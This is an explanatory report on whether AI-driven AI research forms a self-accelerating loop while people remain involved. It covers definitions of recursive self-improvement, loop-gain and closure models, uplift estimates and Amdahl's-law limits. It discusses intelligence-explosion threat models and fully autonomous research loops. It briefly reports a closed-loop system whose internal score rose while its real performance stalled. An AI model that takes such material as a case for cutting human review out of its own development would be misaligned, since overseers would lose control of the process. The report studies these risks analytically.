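# Whether AI-Driven Research Forms a Self-Improving Loop Before People Leave It

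## The AI development cycle and what it means to close it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 it also described, in part, ordinary work at AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Institute calls this AI R&D automation, which means handing over to AI systems the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems.

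Three questions about this arrangement are often confused: whether AI speeds up AI research, whether the faster research produces AI that speeds it up further, and whether the work still needs people. In principle, the answer to all three could be yes in the same laboratory. This is easy to miss because much of the vocabulary developed around scenarios in which people have already left the research.

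### One turn of the cycle

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, takes two broad kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns them to research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and divide computing power among projects. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and gather data. In practice, the two jobs overlap.

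The cycle starts when someone chooses a direction, such as better performance on long programming tasks or lower running costs. The next step is to come up with ideas for getting there, such as a new way of scoring answers during training or a different mix of data. An engineer or an agent turns an idea into code and tests it, often on a small model because testing everything at full size would cost too much. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these trials, not for the final training run or for serving users.

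Someone then has to judge the results. A small gain may be noise or may vanish in a larger model, and a trial of a sound idea may fail because of a bug in the code. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort. The ideas that survive go into a large training run, which produces a new model. Staff evaluate the model's abilities and dangers, then deploy it to customers and internally.

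The outputs of AI development feed back into it at several points, some of them before the public sees anything. The most obvious output is the finished model. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often begin using a new model before its release, so it may already be writing experiments for its successor while customers still have the old one. Models also produce training material. One laboratory employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for good results, for training future models. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade solutions. A faster training program speeds up every later run that uses it, whether a person or a model wrote it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower route, in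 which better models earn more money and the earnings buy more computing power.

The routes differ in how long they take. A repaired script can help the next experiment the same afternoon, but a better training method helps only after somebody has trained a model with it, tested that model and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the time one trip round the loop takes.

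### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's term

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord makes explicit what Good implied, that this step can repeat, with each new system better than the last at building its successor.

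Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. They think the term plausibly began in that work, though they call its origin unclear.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better designer need not set off an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work stalls because it needs something the machine cannot supply. Good's argument also starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, so it assumes from the outset that people are not needed. It is therefore little help in understanding a laboratory where machines do most of the work and people direct it.

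### Feedback, closure, autonomy and acceleration

For that case, it helps to distinguish four properties, of which feedback is the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and say that most technologies arguably qualify. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the years when staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor. That was feedback, but the engineer made every decision, and if the code went into a script that nobody ran again, it contributed nothing to the next model.

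Closure is the fraction of a potential gain in research productivity that survives testing, integration and training and returns in the next system. Suppose a model finds a change that should let a laboratory do 10% more research, but the next system delivers only a 4% gain. Closure is then 0.4. It differs from uplift, which is the ratio of the research work a person completes with AI to what they complete without it. A researcher who uses AI to finish three experiments in the time that one used to take has an uplift of three, even if all three are discarded.

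Closure can be high even when people run everything and there is no lasting acceleration. Suppose an AI system doubles the efficiency of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. An engineer checks the change, and the next training run gets the whole benefit. If the kernels started at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, a case that Cunningham and colleagues use, the doubling brings them to that maximum and no further gain is possible.

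Autonomy is the degree to which the cycle runs without human decisions or labour. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, in which the model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This loop is very autonomous within a goal that people set beforehand. But because it is a test, Anthropic need not add the model's improvements to the code that trains the next Claude.

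The strongest property is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Loop gain is a convenient way to think about this. It is the size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes after one pass round the loop. With a loop gain of 0.5, a 10% improvement in research productivity leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total levels off at roughly 20%. With a loop gain of 1.2, the successive improvements are 10%, 12% and 14.4%, and they keep growing until the gain changes.

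Such acceleration does not require autonomy. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 modelled a million years of human history in which the population's growth rate rose roughly in line with its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology let them feed more people, so growth accelerated even though humans did all the work.

The properties therefore partly depend on one another. Acceleration requires feedback, and enough closure for some of the output to return to the cycle, but it doesn't require autonomy. Autonomy doesn't guarantee acceleration either, since a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow as good ideas ran out. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from what they call R&D automatability, the point at which AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same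 cost. A company might reach that point and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow adoption, so their presence is poor evidence that the loop needs them.

### The dispute over the word

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". The AI Security Institute reports a similar usage, in which RSI is the full automation of the process with no human intervention. Journalists have also adopted this usage. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios explainer, describes a model building better versions of itself "without human guidance".

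Ord, by contrast, applies the term "very inclusively". His usage covers cases ranging from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether progress explodes or the gains soon fizzle out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a definition between these. It requires a compounding loop, in which an improved system makes further improvements, but does not require that people be absent. By that definition, the Institute sees RSI already emerging inside frontier companies.

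The strict usage provides a fairly clear test, which is whether a person had to intervene. It also reserves the term for the situation in which human control is most obviously at stake. Its drawback is that a company can truthfully say "not yet" for years while its loop gain rises above one. For example, Anthropic writes in its own essay that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, a conservative reading of the company's evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person would be steering far more work. None of that acceleration would count as RSI under Anthropic's definition.

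Ord's usage avoids this problem and suits a mathematical treatment, in which the human share of the work is a variable. But it means that announcing RSI has begun conveys almost no information. Ord's examples of partial automation go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. If that counts as RSI, the interesting questions are how much and how fast, which the term doesn't specify.

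"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which could happen without capabilities becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; the equations would stop fitting the world before then. Given this ambiguity, Cunningham and colleagues mostly set "RSI" aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration. That seems the right choice, because researchers can quantify acceleration without first agreeing on how many people may remain involved in the research.

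### How published loops grade

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies the kinds of systems they describe by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer accepts or rejects an assistant's code. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

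The survey calls this scale "degree of loop closure", which is slightly misleading because the scale measures autonomy. A system can approve all its own changes and still lose most of their benefit before the next model.

Nearly all the papers belong to the human-on-the-loop grade. By subject, 393 deal with systems that improve while in use, 340 with training, 318 with the judges and tests that define "better", and only 139 with automating research itself; the other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Closed loops are sparse in every category. Chen, Wang and Qu care most about the ones that also rewrite their own standard of success. They call these open-ended RSI, as opposed to bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. (This gives the term yet another meaning.)

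A-Evolve-Training may be the closest published approach to a closed loop. The system ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human in the loop, it proposed changes to data and training recipes, launched runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its performance on the external target did not change, and the system revised its search to count a high internal score against a candidate. People had still specified the objective and the range of permitted changes.

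The survey is moderately strong evidence. It covers a sample of papers, sorted largely by keyword rules on titles and abstracts, with corrections by one annotator. About one in seven of the 379 papers from its second search are off topic. More seriously, frontier laboratories publish only part of their work, so the survey may miss the most advanced loops. A smaller census in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) is consistent with the view that loops depend on automatic checks. Of 45 self-improving systems, 31 closed their loop on a target that a machine can verify, such as a test suite or an answer key, and 14 on an open-ended one.

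A loop is recursive if it gets better at making improvements, whoever checks its changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, looked for evidence of this in 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. A higher final score shows a better product, but to show a better improver, researchers need to compare the earlier and later versions of the improvement procedure using the same starting system and budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 4 made this comparison. The other 22 may well be right, but their published comparisons cannot distinguish a better improver from a better starting point or a larger budget.

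### Putting numbers on the loop

Measuring a loop inside a laboratory takes a few more concepts, including algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training computation one needs to reach a given level of capability. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A run that would have taken 700 hours now takes one hour on the same machines. They note that a fuller account would also include practical abilities and allow for different gains at different scales.

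Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a speaker who gives an example. If a model needs 100 units of computation to train and someone finds a fourfold improvement in efficiency, 25 units will now train the same model. Alternatively, the laboratory can use its 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400, so its effective compute has quadrupled with the same chips.

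Capability itself is harder to measure, partly because models improve until they score near the maximum on existing tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. If two models both score 99% on an old test, but the first scores 10% and the second 40% on a harder one, an index that draws on both tests can rank the second model higher. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their calculations but warn that it has flaws.

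Elasticity connects these quantities by measuring the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more experimental compute yields 0.4% more algorithmic improvements, the elasticity is 0.4, and doubling the compute yields far less than double the improvements. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues build, greater algorithmic efficiency raises capability, which helps people and AI systems find further efficiencies faster. Each of these two links has its own elasticity, and a low elasticity in one can hold back the whole loop no matter how high the other is.

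## When a loop that includes people sustains its own acceleration

Most economic models of AI improving AI build on an equation with no AI in it. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain how technology could keep advancing while good ideas became harder to find. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI research means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for researchers finding the easy ideas first.

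Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 1, it halves every time algorithmic efficiency doubles. One round of hiring raises growth only temporarily, because the extra researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because the population that produced it did too.

So the equation contains feedback, since today's technology affects tomorrow's discoveries, but that feedback doesn't produce self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues express it as an elasticity, in which raising A by 1% changes the speed of discovery by (1−β)%. Growth accelerates by itself only if that figure is above 1%. The research they review puts it well below 1% in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. It is also below 1% for software and AI algorithms when this is the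 only feedback.

### Adding AI to the research

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute then combine into a single quantity, research effort, which produces better algorithms. This creates a second and more important loop, from better algorithms to a more capable model and back. If all outside inputs stay fixed, progress accelerates by itself when

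return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The loop gain is the product of three quantities. The first is the return to research, written λ/β in Jones's notation, which is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency, after allowing for later ideas being harder to find. The second is the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research a laboratory gets done with a better model. The third is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, or how much better the model becomes when its training becomes more efficient.

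None of these quantities requires people to be absent. Suppose a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a model that helps a fully staffed laboratory do 7% more research. If the return to research is 1.5, that extra research eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by another 10.5%. The loop gain is then 1.05, even if people chose every project and approved every change. People can still hold the gain down, because when a better model speeds up only some of the work, the remaining work limits how much faster research can go overall.

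Removing people entirely doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Ord describes a common model of full automation, in which AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. Putting that into Jones's equation changes the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as a return to research above one. (Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, since the systems become cheaper to run but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound.)

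### Closure and the difficulty of further progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to one small improvement. His "reproduction number" works rather like the one in epidemiology, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes:

reproduction number = closure × recursive gain ÷ hardening

Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the effect were lost. Closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system. Hardening is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as research advances. The reproduction number is closure times recursive gain, divided by hardening. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that reaches the next system, and the advance has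 made further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so the improvement's effects shrink with each pass. If the laboratory raises closure to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the number rises to 1.2 and the effects grow with each pass, even if the models have not become any better at research.

Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold. The two thresholds match exactly if one measures capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. In that case, hardening is Jones's β and the reproduction number is the loop gain. Burtsev's version has the advantage of a separate term for losses between a discovery and its use.

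That term can be high with people involved, for example when an engineer checks a faster kernel and the next training run gets the whole benefit. It can also be low when a thousand agents work all night unsupervised, because their changes may fail evaluation, the laboratory may have no safe way to run them, or they may work but never be used in the successor.

Closure can also change with the volume of work. A review team that can handle ten proposals a day may become a bottleneck at a thousand. Removing the team could then raise closure, unless the reviewers were catching mistakes that would have ruined a training run. Burtsev's formula allows for both cases, and nobody has measured closure in a frontier laboratory well enough to say which is more common.

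### A first estimate of the loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for their condition. For the return to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff numbers and experimental compute have each grown at about that rate. On a steady growth path, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so they get a return of 1.

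To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They get a slope of about 6.5 for the index against the natural logarithm of training compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because it also doubles effective compute.

The loop gain therefore exceeds one if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

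The actual response is hard to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI gave engineers any uplift. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey for the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) of Claude Mythos Preview. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, each point contributed ln(4)/16, or about 9%. The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A loop gain of one would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

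### What a gain below one still does

A loop gain of 0.56 isn't enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but it can still make progress much faster. This follows from Cunningham and colleagues' own growth equation. On a steady path, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g, equals the return to research multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Effort grows partly because the laboratory adds outside inputs such as staff and experimental compute. It also grows because AI gets better, and with training compute held fixed, AI gets better only through algorithmic progress. Writing s for the growth that outside inputs would produce alone and G for the loop gain,

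g = s + G × g

and therefore

g = s ÷ (1 − G)

The feedback multiplies the steady rate of progress by 1/(1−G). The table shows the effect for four loop gains. The figures are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. They assume that all the elasticities stay constant, outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, and training compute doesn't grow. The last column is for a laboratory whose outside inputs alone would double algorithmic efficiency each year.

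| Loop gain | Multiplier on steady algorithmic progress | Share of progress due to feedback | Yearly gain in efficiency, if outside inputs alone give 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 30% | 2.7× |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 56% | 4.8× |
| 0.80 | 5 | 80% | 32× |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% | about 1,000,000× |

The table shows why the same error in a measured gain matters much more when the gain is near one than when it is near zero, and why being below the threshold is not very reassuring by itself. The bottom row is not a forecast, because the elasticities would not stay constant while algorithms became a million times more efficient.

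The full speed-up also takes time. In the same equation, if the gain is below one and outside effort triples each year, the growth rate of efficiency can at most triple each year. A laboratory that jumped from no feedback to a gain of 0.95 would therefore need at least 2.7 years to reach the full twentyfold speed-up. The difference between a gain below one and a gain above one would become clear if outside inputs stopped growing, because growth would then decline if the gain were below one but keep rising for as long as the gain stayed above one.

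Tom Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* applies the same multiplier to the period after full automation. Davidson assumes that computing power continues to grow and that the software feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. The speed-up from feedback is then proportional to 1/(1−r), where r is his equivalent of the loop gain. He separately accounts for a population of AI researchers that would grow faster than today's human one. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, overall AI progress becomes 2.1 times as fast.

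Burtsev's simulations show how feedback below the threshold can add up. Without feedback, his model reaches a level he labels artificial general intelligence after 24 years and a superintelligence level after 96. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never comes near one, shortens those times to about 21 and 74 years. He chose the thresholds and parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the specific times mean little. The pattern is more useful because it shows that weak feedback can barely move the nearer milestone yet bring the distant one forward by more than two decades.

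### How far to trust 0.56

The estimate is fragile, and its errors push it in different directions. The fourfold uplift is staff's own estimate of their productivity gain and is likely too high; Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. The fourfold figure and the 16-point span also refer to different models.

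Even an accurate uplift figure would overstate the growth in research effort, because research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by only about 1.6 times, and the loop gain falls to 0.19. This adjustment may be too large, since a good AI collaborator can help people choose better experiments and so get more from the same computing power.

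We can also estimate the response of research effort to capability from research spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if laboratories spend efficiently, this response equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older data imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. No laboratory publishes the spending share, but if it were 10%, the loop gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2. At the upper factor, the share would have to exceed about half for the gain to pass one, and at the lower factor no share would be enough. I would not rely heavily on this estimate, because the factor comes from dividing the results of two separate studies that used different tasks and models. Still, it suggests that 0.56 is on the high side for the period it covers.

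The return to research could be too high or too low, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an improvement of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey by Anson Ho of Epoch AI for a figure of ten times a year across the whole development process. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The next table uses each rate in the calibration and holds everything else fixed.

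| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement | Return to research | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| MIRI | 60× | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The two larger gains are probably too high. If algorithms have improved faster recently, that may be because laboratories have put in more effort, but the calculation still assumes that effort only triples. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. For any given rate of progress, faster growth in effort implies a lower return to research. The four estimates also measure different things, and matching a known capability may well be easier than reaching it first.

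Forethought, a research organisation, tends to estimate a higher return to research. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a return above one. The paper measures effort by the number of human researchers, so it has to adjust separately for computing power. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists returns of about 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. After adjustments, it cites a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that a fully automated software loop would accelerate at roughly 50%.

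All of these estimates also rely on returns from a period when research effort grew more slowly than it may soon grow. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. If the tools for dividing up and coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard models hold. If the tools improve more slowly, an explosion may arrive later, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

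The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which looks like the firmest of the three numbers, was calibrated on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales, and in experiments they traced much of the difference to algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. If training compute stopped growing, new algorithms might therefore add less capability than the figure of 6.5 implies.

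### A gain that changes over time

The biggest reason to doubt that the loop gain is still 0.56 is that this figure is an average over 16 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues expect research effort to respond more strongly to capability as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the fourfold uplift was real but all of it came in the last eight points, the loop gain over those points would be 1.1, while the average over all 16 would still be 0.56. The published data can't rule this out.

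The gain can also fall. If training a model takes 100 hours, split equally between two processes, and AI can speed up only one, then making that process ten times as fast cuts the total to 55 hours. Even infinite speed would cut it only to 50. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI became useful for the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think AI's uneven abilities make them likely.

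Their calibration also leaves out a loop through the efficiency of running models. If AI can run itself with less compute, the same chips support more AI researchers, which may push the total gain above one even when the main loop's gain is below one. An experiment they cite suggests that this loop is weak for now. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements early, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

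Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how the model relates capability to the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their uncertainty seems justified. The evidence favours an average gain below one over the period since coding agents appeared, mainly because the uplift figure is probably inflated, but it is much less informative about the gain from the newest models.

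### Why fast progress doesn't settle it

Burtsev explains that how fast models are improving can't substitute for the elasticities, because more researchers or more computing power can speed up progress without changing how much each improvement contributes to the next one. In his basic model, a higher baseline rate of research brings improvements sooner but also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the two effects cancel in the reproduction number.

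Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With the calibration's slope of 6.5, growth of 4.5 times a year adds nearly 10 ECI points annually, even if AI contributes nothing to research. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 more. An observer who saw only the 17-point rise could not tell whether the loop gain was zero or 0.9.

A loop that has only just crossed the threshold is easy to miss because it may look ordinary. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1, improvements take half a year to return to research, and hardening would otherwise cut research productivity by about 63% a year. In Burtsev's equation, a 1% lead in capability then takes nearly eleven years to become a 2% lead. The acceleration would be real, but nobody could distinguish it from normal variation in benchmark scores. A better test would follow several generations of models and compare how much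 each gain in research ability adds to the next, given the same resources.

### Loops that cross between laboratories

Improvements also spread between laboratories, because researchers read each other's papers, change employers, use the same software and sometimes have access to the same models. Suppose each of two laboratories has an internal loop gain of 0.7 and also gets 0.4 of a unit of improvement from every unit the other achieves. If both start with a 10% improvement, the next pass gives each of them 7% from its own work and 4% from the other's, for a total of 11%. The pass after that gives 12.1%, and the gains keep growing. Without the other's improvements, each laboratory's gains would shrink to 7% and then 4.9%.

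Burtsev generalises this to any number of laboratories by arranging their internal gains and transfers in a matrix. The combined gain is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole network amplifies an improvement as its effects circulate. In one simulation, three laboratories that are each below the threshold share improvements freely and go from his general-intelligence level to his superintelligence level in 2.8 years. A group of closed laboratories with stronger internal loops takes 6.1 years, even though the sharing group puts in 20% less research effort. These inputs are invented, and real transfers between frontier companies may be much smaller. But a company that correctly measures its own gain as 0.8 can't conclude from that figure that the industry's combined gain is below one.

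The same mathematics applies to sectors of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback to the technological one. Growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh diminishing returns, so no single sector has to pass the threshold by itself.

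A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes full automation of software research but automation of only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The result is striking for partial automation across the economy, since people still do nearly all the work outside software. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory where people still direct the research, because the simulation assumes that software research needs no people. Such limited automation elsewhere could plausibly matter because returns to research may be higher in other fields. Forethought estimates a return of about 4 for chip technology.

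Whether accelerating progress leads to a singularity also depends on the equation. In the standard models, the speed of progress is A raised to a constant power, and any power above one sends A to infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. If the speed of progress is instead A × log(A), the elasticity is always slightly above one but gets closer to one as A grows. Progress then accelerates forever, faster than any exponential, but A never reaches infinity.

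## How the remaining human steps limit the speed-up

People limit the loop gain mainly through its second quantity, the response of research effort to capability, because a better model leaves their steps as slow as before. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall result. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

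speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The part in brackets is the job's new time as a share of its old time. If AI does half the work at unlimited speed, the speed-up is 2, as in the earlier example of a 100-hour training process. If AI does 90% at unlimited speed, the speed-up is 10. If it does that 90% only ten times as fast, the job takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the old time, and the speed-up is about 5.3.

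In that last case, the human tenth of the work takes up more than half of the remaining time. Making the AI another 1% faster then yields only about 0.47% more research. Once the AI is a hundred times as fast, the same improvement yields 0.08%. This diminishing return matters more for the loop than the cap of 10 does, because it lowers the loop gain long before the speed-up gets near the cap.

### What the law assumes

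Amdahl's law describes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions and assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Suppose a laboratory has five people who write code and five who interpret experiments. If AI takes over the coding and the five coders leave, the others interpret experiments at their old pace and the laboratory produces no more than before. Its output doubles, as the law predicts, only if the coders can learn to interpret experiments.

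The proportions can also change, since a laboratory may be able to replace judgement with more experiments. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a successful experiment one time in five, and an agent one time in fifty. The agent can find as many improvements by running ten times as many experiments, if the laboratory has enough computing power and an automatic test for success. Without such a test, somebody has to read ten times as many results, and the human work moves from choosing experiments to judging them.

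At the other extreme, tasks are strict complements, and more of one is worthless without more of the other. If a person must approve every large training run, producing more plans adds nothing until someone approves them. Amdahl's law holds exactly in this case.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. It is zero for strict complements and rises as one input becomes a better replacement for the other. Suppose again that AI does half the work at unlimited speed. In the standard formula, the cap on the speed-up is 2 if the elasticity is zero and 4 if it is 0.5. There is no cap if the elasticity is 1 or more.

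### Inferring uplift from eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) in July, tried to get around this uncertainty. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and Kwa asked how much more research that implied. The model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. With an elasticity of 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is

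uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding.

Kwa then varied the elasticity and found that the answer hardly changed. The table compares this with starting from a known speed-up per hour of coding. The second column applies the same formula to an eightfold hourly speed-up, and the other columns start from eight times the output.

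| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if an hour of coding yields 8× as much | Uplift if total code output rises 8× | Hourly coding speed-up this requires | Share of time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 23× | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8× | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.8× | 83% |

Code output is more informative than coding speed because it also reflects how people spend their time. If coding and other work are complements, people who can suddenly code much faster will switch to the other work, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. If they are good substitutes, people will code for most of the day, and a speed-up of less than five times is enough. If they are strict complements, code output could at most double, because people could at most double the other half of their work by spending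 all their time on it. The eightfold rise would therefore rule out the strictest version of Amdahl's law, as long as the new code is useful.

That condition is the weak point, because developers in an earlier METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the real increase in code from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and the uplift to 2.1. A colleague, Nate Rush, suggested that much of the new code may also have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code and, by the same formula, an uplift of only 1.6.

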